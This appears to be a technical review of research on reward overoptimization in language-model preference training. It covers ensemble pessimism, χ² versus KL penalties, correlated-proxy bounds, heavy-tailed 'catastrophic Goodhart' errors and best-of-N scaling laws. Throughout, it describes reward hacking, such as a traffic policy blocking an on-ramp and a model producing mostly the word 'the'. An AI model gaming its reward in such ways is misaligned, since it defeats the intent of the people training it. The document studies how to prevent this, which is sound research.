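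Barla and colleagues argue in an appendix that early stopping isn't a practical alternative, because a developer can't monitor the quality of a model's answers during training and loss on held-out comparisons is a poor substitute. In their DPO runs, checkpoints with a higher held-out loss often had better win rates, and stopping at the lowest loss picked a worse checkpoint. This agrees with what Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024. But a developer can measure win rates during training, and the win rate on separate prompts might work as a stopping rule. Generating and judging the answers of an 8-billion-parameter model took about 30 minutes on one GPU, while one epoch of training took 3.6 hours.

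The choice of sampling method made a measurable difference. These are the win rates for the Llama model.

| Epoch | Rejection sampling (%) | Token by token (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.7 ± 1.6 | 67.8 ± 1.6 |
| 2 | 68.1 ± 1.7 | 65.4 ± 1.6 |
| 3 | 69.1 ± 1.6 | 65.3 ± 1.7 |

Both columns fall slightly after the first epoch, but the drop from the first epoch to the third is less than two standard errors of the difference. The standard errors reflect variation between prompts, not between training runs. All the runs used the same random seed, whereas DPO's win rates in the χPO experiment varied noticeably from seed to seed.

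### Does the theorem explain the win rates?

Barla and colleagues conclude that removing all-policy coverage from the analysis avoids overoptimization in practice. The experiment can't confirm this, because the bound is $10^{233}$ and the ensemble is about a thousand times smaller than the proof requires. At least three other explanations also fit the data.

PEPO's apparent resistance to overoptimization may partly reflect slower training. With four members, each trains on a quarter of the data and gets a quarter as many updates per epoch as DPO. A member therefore needs four times as many epochs to reach the number of updates at which DPO peaked, so a curve of win rate against epochs would look flatter for PEPO even if its members were just as prone to overoptimization. Plotting win rate against KL divergence or the number of updates would show whether this matters. Slower training doesn't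 easily explain why PEPO's best win rate is higher, though.

Averaging could explain that, since combining several separately trained models usually cancels some of their individual errors, with or without pessimism. Barla and colleagues tried replacing the minimum with the average probability minus $\eta$ times the standard deviation across members. Their proof extends to this rule if $\eta = \sqrt{L-1}$, which for two members reproduces the minimum exactly. If the members give a response probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, the average is 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the result is 0.2. They found that a value much smaller than the proof requires, such as $\eta = 0.1$, worked better. In the example, it gives 0.29, close to the plain average. The ensemble's benefit may therefore come mostly from averaging. Combining the same trained members by a plain average would test this directly.

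The third explanation applies to χPO. At $R_{\max} = 10$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under its penalty can make any response at most 101 times as likely as under the reference policy. For a 100-token answer, that is an average increase in probability of about 4.7% per token. If the good answers in UltraFeedback come from stronger models and would need a much larger increase to become likely, the penalty would keep χPO from learning to produce them. χPO would then have a low win rate because it moved too little from the reference policy, the opposite of overoptimization.

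Barla and colleagues expect the gap to narrow on data from the reference policy, but they tested that case only in the bandit, where PEPO and χPO both did well. They also tried three ensemble sizes for PEPO but only one setting for χPO. A fairer test would first fine-tune the reference policy on the dataset's preferred responses, as Rafailov and colleagues recommend, and then tune χPO.

### Reward-model ensembles on gold reward

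Earlier work on reward models compares averaging and pessimism more cleanly, because it has a gold reward. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the experiment of Gao and colleagues with open models. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion, and the proxies 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. They trained the proxies on comparisons for 46,000 prompts, once with the gold model's labels and once with 25% of those labels flipped to imitate disagreement among people.

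Each ensemble had five proxies that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. All five were trained on all the comparisons, because training on less data gave worse proxies. PEPO's proof instead requires training the members on disjoint data so that they are independent, which makes each member weaker.

Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Under best-of-N sampling with 44-million-parameter proxies and clean labels, all three avoided overoptimization up to $N = 12{,}500$, where the coverage coefficient is about 6,250. They raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% over the average single proxy. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the improvement was up to about 75%, but the mean overoptimized while the two pessimistic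 methods, the minimum and the variance penalty, did not.

With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without notably reducing gold reward. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2 to do the same, which lowered its final gold reward. The two pessimistic rules matched or beat the single proxy at every KL weight tested, so the result doesn't depend on a badly tuned baseline. The gains also held with larger proxies or more data.

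Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each of three tasks, which produced 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that are faithful to a news article. The judges were two larger models, a T5 reward model trained on the same preference data and PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data.

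The 25 models performed almost identically on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries was 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They disagreed much more about responses that optimization had selected. When one reward model picked the best of several responses, models with a different pretraining seed scored the pick much lower than models with the same seed did. Two models with different pretraining seeds chose different winners from 16 responses more than half the time on both the Reddit and assistant tasks. Increasing model size did not eliminate the differences between pretraining seeds.

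Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of five were more robust than single models, and that ensembles with different pretraining seeds were more robust than those that differed only in fine-tuning. Using the minimum of the members' rewards did worse than using the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation. They trained policies roughly to convergence at each of several KL weights. Coste and colleagues had instead tracked gold reward and KL divergence during training, when a policy may not yet have reached the best reward available at its current divergence.

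### Errors that every member shares

Policies trained with ensembles in the 2023 human-data study still had flaws. Their summaries were too short when the training rewarded factual accuracy and too long when it rewarded summary quality, and the assistant overused formulaic answer formats. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that all the reward models in an ensemble made similar errors, so none of them gave these responses a low score.

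Pessimism can't detect errors that all ensemble members share. Member $m$'s error on a response can be written as $b + u_m$, where $b$ is the shared error and $u_m$ is independent noise with standard deviation $s$. If the noise is normally distributed, the lowest of five scores is on average $1.16s$ below the members' expected score. If $b = 3s$, the pessimistic score still overrates the response by about $1.84s$ on average. Canceling the shared error would take more than 400 members, and an ensemble that large would underrate every response without a shared error by about $3s$.

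Disagreement between members reflects $s$ but not $b$. More comparisons shrink the part of $s$ that comes from random label errors, but not a bias in the labelers or in the pretrained network. As the data grow, the members can therefore agree more closely on a wrong score. PEPO's theorem avoids this problem by assuming a tabular setting with no pretraining and Bradley-Terry labels with no bias.

The language models in the PEPO experiment don't satisfy that assumption. Disjoint data make the members' label noise independent, but all the members start from the same frozen network, so they resemble the fine-tuning ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues more than the pretraining ensembles. They also all learn from GPT-4's scores, so if GPT-4 overrates a certain format, every member learns to prefer it, and the ensemble's minimum score for that format stays high. A judge with a similar bias might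 then count the result as an improvement.

Shared label bias may also explain why the two 2023 studies differ on how much ensembles can fix. In Coste and colleagues' setup, the gold model both produced the labels and scored the policies, so its biases counted as true quality. With human labels and a separate judge, biases in the labels can show up as errors.

Later researchers mostly tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compares three separate reward models with one network that has three output layers. With a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, the shared network and the separate models reached similar gold reward after 15 epochs of PPO, and both avoided the decline seen with a single reward model. The shared network needed one epoch of reward training, compared with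 three for the separate models.

The survey of related work in *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other ways to save computation, such as averaging the weights of several reward models into one or giving each ensemble member its own LoRA adapter. Most of these methods share more of the network, which makes members more likely to make the same errors. In one comparison from that survey, LoRA ensembles were more effective against reward hacking than ensembles that differ only in their output layers. This fits the shared-error explanation, because adapters can change a network's internal features, while separate output layers all use the same ones.

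## When the true reward lies outside the model class

More comparisons will not remove an error that every member of an ensemble shares. The guarantees for χPO and for DPO with a fine-tuning loss assume realizability, which rules out this problem, but that assumption is doubtful when the proxy is a smaller network than the gold model.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, do not assume that the true reward lies in the model class. They take the proxy as given, however a developer obtained it, and ask how closely it tracks the true reward on the reference policy's behavior.

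### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

One example is a traffic simulator in which a trained policy drives a few of the cars. The true reward is the negative of the average commute time, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. Under ordinary human driving, higher average speeds accompany shorter commutes. A policy trained only on speed parks its car on the on-ramp and blocks everyone behind it, so the highway traffic moves freely while the commutes of the blocked cars grow without limit.

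To make this precise, standardize both rewards by subtracting the reference policy's average and dividing by the standard deviation under the reference policy. Call the standardized true reward $Z$ and the standardized proxy $\tilde Z$. The proxy is $r$-correlated if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\tilde Z\,Z\big] = r > 0.$$

Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Under this definition, the proxy can be arbitrarily wrong on behavior that the reference policy almost never shows. But the definition excludes proxies that were bad from the start, such as the true reward with its sign reversed.

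A learned reward that fits well meets the definition. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the proxy's mean squared error under the reference policy is at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the true reward's variance, then $r \ge 1-\epsilon$.

### Low training error and a large loss

A proxy whose correlation with the true reward is near 1 can still fail after optimization. Suppose a prompt has a good response and a bad one, each with reference probability of almost one half, and the proxy correctly gives them their true rewards of 1 and 0. A third response has reference probability one in a million and a true reward of 0, but the proxy gives it 2. The mean squared error is $4\times10^{-6}$, so the correlation $r$ is at least 0.99998. A policy that maximizes the proxy always gives the third response, so its true reward is 0.

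A small enough training error would rule this out. If the mean squared error is $\delta$, the error on a response with reference probability $p$ is at most $\sqrt{\delta/p}$. But for a 100-token response whose tokens each have probability one half, this bound guarantees an error below 0.1 only if $\delta$ is below about $10^{-32}$.

A penalty changes how much the outcome depends on $p$. With the reverse KL penalty at $\beta = 0.1$, the policy gives the good response 96% of the time and the third response 4% of the time, but at $\beta = 0.05$ it gives the third response 99.9% of the time. At $\beta = 0.05$, any response that the proxy overrates this much gets most of the policy's probability if its reference probability is above about one in a billion, and the rarest of these responses barely affect the training error. The mixed χ² penalty at $\beta = 0.05$ raises the third response's probability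 only about twentyfold, to 0.002%, and the policy earns nearly 1. A reverse KL penalty of 0.2 would do almost as well, with 99.3% on the good response. The advantage of χ² here is that it still works when the strength is badly chosen.

### A lower bound on the true gain

The correlation alone is enough for a bound. Write the standardized true reward as $Z = r\tilde Z + e$. Under the reference policy, the remainder $e$ has mean 0 and variance $1-r^2$. Let $G$ be the trained policy's average of $Z$, which is its true gain in standard deviations, and let $\tilde G$ be its average of $\tilde Z$. Then $G = r\tilde G + \mathbb{E}_\pi[e]$, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the last term:

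$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-1\Big)e\right] \ge -\sqrt{\chi^2}\,\sqrt{1-r^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad G \;\ge\; r\,\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}.$$

Laidlaw and colleagues split the proxy instead, as $\tilde Z = rZ + e'$, which leads in the same way to

$$G \;\ge\; \frac1r\Big(\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

Both bounds are correct, and the second is the larger whenever it is positive. The exact worst case over all true rewards with correlation $r$ comes from Liu and colleagues, in their 2026 work on correlated proxies:

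$$G \;\ge\; r\,\tilde G - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \tilde G^2}.$$

The improvement arises because $e$ is uncorrelated with the proxy, so the part of the policy's shift that follows the proxy cannot make $e$ worse on average. The exact bound and the published one both reach zero at $\tilde G = \sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, so they certify the same policies as improvements.

These bounds need neither a model class nor the Bradley-Terry formula, and they hold for any policy that gives only responses the reference policy could give. However, none of their terms automatically shrinks with more data, whereas the error term in χPO's theorem falls like $1/\sqrt n$. If the proxy's network cannot represent the true reward, $r$ stays below 1 and the penalty term remains.

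The reference policy has $\tilde G = 0$ and $\chi^2 = 0$, so its bound is zero. A policy that maximizes the bound therefore cannot be worse than the reference policy, which rules out reward hacking by definition. It may not be better, though. For every $r$ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct one problem where some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a positive bound, and another where maximizing the bound gives the best possible policy.

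### Best-of-N at a correlation of 0.9

Best-of-N sampling makes a good test because its χ² divergence is exactly $N^2/(2N-1) - 1$. Suppose the proxy scores of the reference policy's responses are normally distributed and $r = 0.9$. The proxy gain is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. All gains in the table are in standard deviations. The last column assumes that the proxy equals the true reward plus independent normal noise.

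| $N$ | Proxy gain | χ² | Bound from splitting $Z$ | Published bound | Exact worst case | True gain with independent noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 7.26 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.59 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 31.3 | −0.33 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 2.11 |

At $N = 4$ the exact bound certifies most of the gain that independent noise would allow. At $N = 64$ it certifies none, although the gain under independent noise is still rising. The proxy gain grows roughly like $\sqrt{2\log N}$ while $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ grows like $\sqrt{N/2}$, so for any $r$ below 1 the certified gain eventually falls to zero. It does so at $N \approx 58$ for $r = 0.9$ and a little past $N = 1{,}000$ for $r = 0.99$. Certifying any gain at $N = 60{,}000$, the largest $N$ that Gao and colleagues tried, would require a correlation $r$ of about 0.9997.

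A true reward exists that attains the negative value at $N = 64$, so the bound is tight there. Under that reward, a response at the 95th percentile of the proxy is 1.7 standard deviations better than average, one at the 99th is 0.3 worse, and one at the 99.9th is 1.7 worse. Best-of-64 usually picks from the top 2%, where quality has already fallen sharply. The correlation $r$ under the reference policy is 0.9 both in this case and with independent noise, so a developer can't tell from $r$ which case applies. Gao and colleagues' curves, which rise and then fall, lie somewhere between the two cases.

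The example also treats all variation in reward as variation between responses to the same prompt. With many prompts, some of the correlation can come from both rewards being higher on easy prompts, which doesn't help a policy because it cannot choose its prompts. Suppose 80% of the variance of each reward lies between prompts, where the two agree perfectly, and the correlation within a prompt is only 0.5. The overall $r$ is still 0.9, but best-of-4 gains only 0.46 on the proxy, and even the exact worst case is slightly negative. A high correlation over a mixed set of prompts may therefore be weak evidence that the proxy ranks answers to the same prompt well.

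### Occupancy and action penalties

Maximizing the published bound is equivalent to maximizing the proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\lambda$ is the proxy's standard deviation times $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. In multi-step tasks, the χ² divergence must compare the two policies' occupancy measures, which are how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. The usual penalty in language model training instead compares action probabilities in the situations that the trained policy reaches.

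One example is a glucose simulator in which the policy doses insulin for a patient with diabetes and the proxy weights the cost of insulin above the patient's health. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the action probabilities, but over time it carries the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no f-divergence between action distributions, however scaled, can guarantee an improvement in such tasks.

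To penalize divergence between occupancy measures, they train a second network to distinguish the policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. The network's output estimates the log ratio of the two occupancy measures. This step is unnecessary for a single response to a prompt, because the divergence between occupancy measures then equals the divergence between action distributions.

The comparison covers four simulators and one language model task, with five seeds per setting. The table gives the median true reward for each penalty at its best strength, and higher is better. For the occupancy penalty, it uses the better of two versions, one that counts only situations and one that counts situations with actions.

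| Penalty | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Glucose (thousands) | Gridworld | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| (reference policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −10.24 | −48.9 | 7.62 | – |
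| χ² on occupancy | −1.15 | −10.68 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |

Every unpenalized policy ended far below its reference policy. In the simulators, whether the penalty applied to actions or occupancy mattered more than which divergence it used. In the glucose task, neither action penalty matched the reference policy, while both occupancy penalties cut the loss by about a third. Among occupancy penalties, χ² did better than KL in every simulator except the pandemic one. Among action penalties, KL did slightly better in three of the four. χ² gained most clearly in the gridworld, though the paper's summary overstates this gain by listing 7.07 for KL on occupancy when the full results include 7.62 at another penalty strength.

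The large effect therefore doesn't carry over to ordinary preference training, where the two kinds of penalty are the same. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ once developers train language models over conversations that have many turns or use tools.

### The language model test

The language model result bears most directly on the case for χ² over reverse KL. The proxy was a 70-million-parameter Pythia model fine-tuned on preference data, the policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true reward. The large model did not label the proxy's training data, so the two reward models differed in training signal as well as size. Unlike the seven-penalty comparison by Na and colleagues, this test had a true reward, and Laidlaw and colleagues tuned both penalties on the same nine strengths. They chose the best strength for each penalty by its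 true reward, which a developer could not see. The table gives medians and standard deviations.

| Strength | χ² | KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00008 | 9.20 ± 0.68 | 8.80 ± 2.24 |
| 0.00025 | 14.05 ± 3.27 | 9.48 ± 1.02 |
| 0.0008 | **16.94 ± 0.07** | 8.84 ± 0.42 |
| 0.0025 | 16.84 ± 0.08 | 14.22 ± 2.81 |
| 0.008 | 16.71 ± 0.11 | 12.73 ± 2.75 |
| 0.025 | 16.59 ± 0.11 | **16.81 ± 0.27** |
| 0.08 | 16.43 ± 0.07 | 16.52 ± 0.08 |
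| 0.25 | 16.22 ± 0.10 | 16.33 ± 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 16.13 ± 0.10 | 16.25 ± 0.13 |

The two penalties' best gold rewards differ by 0.13, about one standard error, so they are close to tied on this measure. The strengths tested are roughly a factor of three apart, and each penalty's best strength is one step from a collapse, so a finer search could change the order.

The two columns differ much more in the width of the safe range. Five χ² settings, spanning a factor of 100, beat the reference policy's 16.37, while two KL settings do. We would expect this from the caps on the probability ratio, because weakening the penalty raises the KL cap exponentially but the χ² cap only in proportion. χPO showed the same pattern against DPO.

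This experiment supports the choice of penalty, but it didn't use the bound. The bound's formula for $\lambda$ requires $r$, and the bound applies to the square root of the χ² divergence, whereas the language model runs penalized the divergence itself.

GPT-4o mini also compared the tuned models' answers with the reference policy's. The median win rate was 52.8% for χ² and 51.5% for KL. The five χ² runs all fell between 52% and 54%, while one KL run won only 12% of its comparisons. If these are the same runs as in the table, a standard deviation of 0.27 means that this run's gold reward was lower than the others' by well under one point. The gold reward would then have reflected only a small part of a failure that was obvious in GPT-4o mini's comparisons. Laidlaw and colleagues say they did not train a policy on the gold reward because enough optimization could hack it too.

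### Heavy-tailed errors

The correlation bound requires rewards with a finite standard deviation. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study proxies with errors so extreme that a KL penalty can fail completely. They write the proxy as the true reward plus an error, and call a distribution heavy-tailed if, for large enough $x$, the chance of a value above $x$ exceeds any given decaying exponential in $x$. Stock returns are an example.

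If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target proxy reward and any positive KL budget, some policy reaches the target within the budget. The proof is to raise the probability of responses that score above a threshold $t$, and then increase $t$. Suppose the proxy's error exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$ for $x \ge 1$. Its standard deviation is 0.87, and the responses above $t$ have an average error of $1.5t$. Each row below gives a policy that gains 150 on the proxy.

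| Threshold $t$ | Reference probability above $t$ | Policy's probability above $t$ | KL divergence (nats) | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | $10^{-12}$ | 0.01 | 0.22 | $10^{8}$ |
| $10^6$ | $10^{-18}$ | 0.0001 | 0.0031 | $10^{10}$ |
| $10^8$ | $10^{-24}$ | 0.000001 | 0.00004 | $10^{12}$ |

The KL divergence goes to zero because it depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, and for a heavy-tailed reward that logarithm grows more slowly than the reward.

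The same small divergence also limits any gain in true reward. If the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1, a policy within $d$ nats of the reference can change its average by at most $\sqrt{2d}$, which is 0.08 in the second row. Training therefore produces an enormous score with almost no true improvement, and the policy still answers almost exactly as the reference policy does. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

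The theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training must find them. With a fixed penalty, they think the proxy reward and the KL divergence will more likely both grow, so the true reward could still improve. They are more worried about a cap on KL, or a penalty that training adjusts to hold KL at a target, because a policy can then make its rare hacks more extreme without increasing its KL divergence. Once those hacks supply most of the proxy reward, the policy can raise it further by giving up some quality to make the hacks slightly more frequent. They offer this as a toy argument, without a proof.

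A χ² penalty prevents this if the proxy has a finite standard deviation $\sigma$, because the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the proxy gain to $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$. In the example, a gain of 150 requires a χ² divergence of at least 30,000. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, develop this idea with Rényi divergences. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient. They prove that a Rényi budget keeps the proxy reward finite for a class of heavy-tailed rewards where a KL budget does not, which is a weaker result than a gain in true reward. They also report that higher-order Rényi penalties improved the agreement between proxy and gold reward relative to KL, both with artificially heavy tails and under attacks that search for high-scoring token sequences.

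### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues then checked whether the scores of two real reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, have heavy tails. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 sequences written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia scores looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's scores for Llama's text. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, because one outlier could indicate a heavy tail but a statistical test was consistent with a light one.

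A sample of 16,000 responses gives little evidence about responses rarer than one in 16,000, and the proof depends on far rarer ones. Kwa and colleagues therefore also ran an adversarial search that changes tokens to raise Starling's score. A policy that gives the best sequence they found 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like Llama, gains only about 0.026 in reward with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama. If the reward were heavy-tailed, a policy could gain much more with far less divergence. The search covered a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, so a better search could still find a sequence that exploits the reward model.

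To see the failure happen, Kwa and colleagues had to build it into the proxy reward by adding a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the" to an ordinary reward model. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on this proxy, using PPO with a KL target. Midway through training, the text was reasonable but used "the" more than usual. By the end, the responses consisted largely of that word and the proxy reward had passed one billion. They note that clipping the reward would prevent this. But if the true reward is heavy-tailed, as profit is for a trading program, clipping means the program gets no extra reward for very large gains and no extra penalty for very large losses.

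Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true reward, weakening the KL penalty raises true reward without limit. Such error therefore does not explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues conclude that in real reward models the error probably depends on the true reward.

Kwa and colleagues give an example of how this could work. The true reward follows a standard normal distribution. Mediocre responses, with a true reward between −1 and 1, also receive normal error with a variance of 4, and all other responses receive none. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. Yet a total score above 5 comes from a mediocre response about 20,000 times as often as from an excellent one. However high the threshold, the selected responses never average much more than 1 in true reward.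 (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1, because the better mediocre responses need a smaller error to pass.) A KL penalty cannot remove this limit, because its optimal policy weights responses only by their total score, and mediocre responses far outnumber excellent ones among high scores.

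## Best-of-N and the data-size scaling law

When a proxy is trained on more comparisons, developers should be able to select harder for high scores before its errors do damage. Gao and colleagues saw this trend but found no simple formula for it. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the highest gold reward a developer can reach grows like the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They tested the law mainly with best-of-N sampling, which is also where coverage bounds are easiest to apply, because its KL divergence and coverage coefficient depend only on $N$.

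### How far best-of-N moves from the reference policy

The table lists $\mathrm{KL} = \log N - (N-1)/N$ and $C = N^2/(2N-1)$, from the earlier formulas, for $N$ up to 8,192. It also lists $\sqrt C$, which multiplies the proxy's error in the Cauchy-Schwarz bound, and the average maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution.

| $N$ | KL divergence (nats) | Coverage coefficient | $\sqrt C$ | Average top score |
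|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 8.3 | 2.9 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 32 | 5.7 | 2.34 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 128 | 11.3 | 2.83 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 512 | 22.6 | 3.25 |
| 8,192 | 8.01 | 4,096 | 64.0 | 3.80 |

Raising $N$ from 64 to 8,192 increases the average top score by 62%, but it increases the error that the bound allows elevenfold.

The formulas are exact only if the reference policy almost never repeats a response. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula is otherwise an upper bound, which can be loose. For example, if a policy gives each of two responses with probability one half, its best-of-N version can at most always give the better one. The KL divergence then never exceeds 0.69 and the coverage coefficient never exceeds 2, although the formulas give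 8.0 and 4,096 at $N = 8{,}192$.

If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the KL formula overestimates the divergence by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$. Keeping this error below 0.01 at $N = 8{,}192$ requires a $\delta$ of about $7\times10^{-11}$. A 100-token answer meets this condition if its tokens have an average probability below about 0.79, but a one-word answer usually doesn't. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves similar upper bounds for other divergences, including χ², and allows different responses to have the same score.

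Win rates are a poor way to compare large values of $N$. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-N beats a fresh response from the reference policy at most $N/(N+1)$ of the time, as judged by the reward it selects on. That limit rises only from 98.5% at $N = 64$ to 99.99% at $N = 8{,}192$.

### A ceiling set by the data

Aouad and colleagues derive their law from a simple model. Every possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each response a possible answer with probability $p$. The developer has $M$ comparisons (the number that earlier bounds called $n$) and chooses a policy within a KL divergence of $K$ from a reference policy that knows nothing about the rewards. The policy's gain $\Delta$ over the reference policy's average then satisfies

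$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof bounds the gain separately by the KL budget and by the data. For any function $f$, the average of $f$ under one distribution is at most its KL divergence from a second distribution plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the second. Take $f = t(R-\mu)$, where $R$ is the reward of the chosen response and $t$ is any positive number. Under the reference policy $R$ is normal, so

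$$t\,\Delta \;\le\; K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

Dividing by $t$ and minimizing over $t$ gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Mroueh proves the same inequality for any reward whose tails under the reference policy are no heavier than a normal distribution's.

For the data, note that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so its expected reward stays at $\mu$. The gain therefore cannot exceed the average of $Z$, the amount by which the best compared response that answers the prompt beats $\mu$ (or 0 if none does). On average, at most $2pM$ compared responses answer the prompt. Since $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(R_i-\mu)}$ over those responses,

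$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big] \;\le\; 1 + 2pM\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2} \;\le\; (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

By Jensen's inequality, $t\,\mathbb{E}[Z] \le \log(1+2pM) + t^2\sigma^2/2$. This is the earlier inequality with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$, so the same choice of $t$ completes the proof.

A developer can get within a constant factor of this ceiling by comparing every pair within a fixed group of about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses. With 300,000 comparisons, the group has 774 members. With perfect labels, the comparisons reveal the full ranking, and the developer picks the best member that answers the prompt. When $p = 1$, the gain is about $3.2\sigma$, compared with a ceiling of $5.2\sigma$. Aouad and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry labels give the same growth, because ranking responses by their share of wins averages out the noise as the group grows.

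The ceiling rises slowly with the amount of data. With $p = 0.01$, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises it only from $2.3\sigma$ to $4.2\sigma$. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let the KL budget grow in proportion to $\log(pM)$.

The model does not produce overoptimization, however. Its proxy is each response's expected gold reward given the comparisons, so a policy's average proxy reward equals its average gold reward. Optimizing harder against this proxy can stop raising gold reward but can't lower it. The law limits the peak height of a gold-reward curve, but the fall after the peak must come from flaws in the fitted proxy that the model leaves out.

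### The test with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model as the gold model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model as the reference policy. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, mostly on coding, mathematics and general topics, and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They labeled the pairs either by always choosing the response with the higher gold score or by sampling from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

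This setup fits the assumptions of coverage theorems better than the summarization tests did in two respects. The reference policy generated the compared responses, and the experimenters varied the number of comparisons. The smaller proxies may still be unable to represent the gold reward.

For each proxy, they ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts, with $N$ up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward over all values of $N$. They repeated the test with exponential tilting, which reweights the 8,192 responses by the exact solution for the reverse KL penalty. They fitted straight lines in $\sqrt{\log M}$, $\log M$, $\sqrt M$ and $M$, each with a free slope and intercept. The table gives each fit's $R^2$ in four of the ten settings.

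| Proxy | Labels | Method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt M$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Perfect | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Perfect | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results are clearly inconsistent with growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt M$, but they barely separate $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fits slightly better for the smallest proxy, though paired tests found no significant difference between the two for that proxy in any setting. With perfect labels, the tests favored $\sqrt{\log M}$ for both larger proxies.

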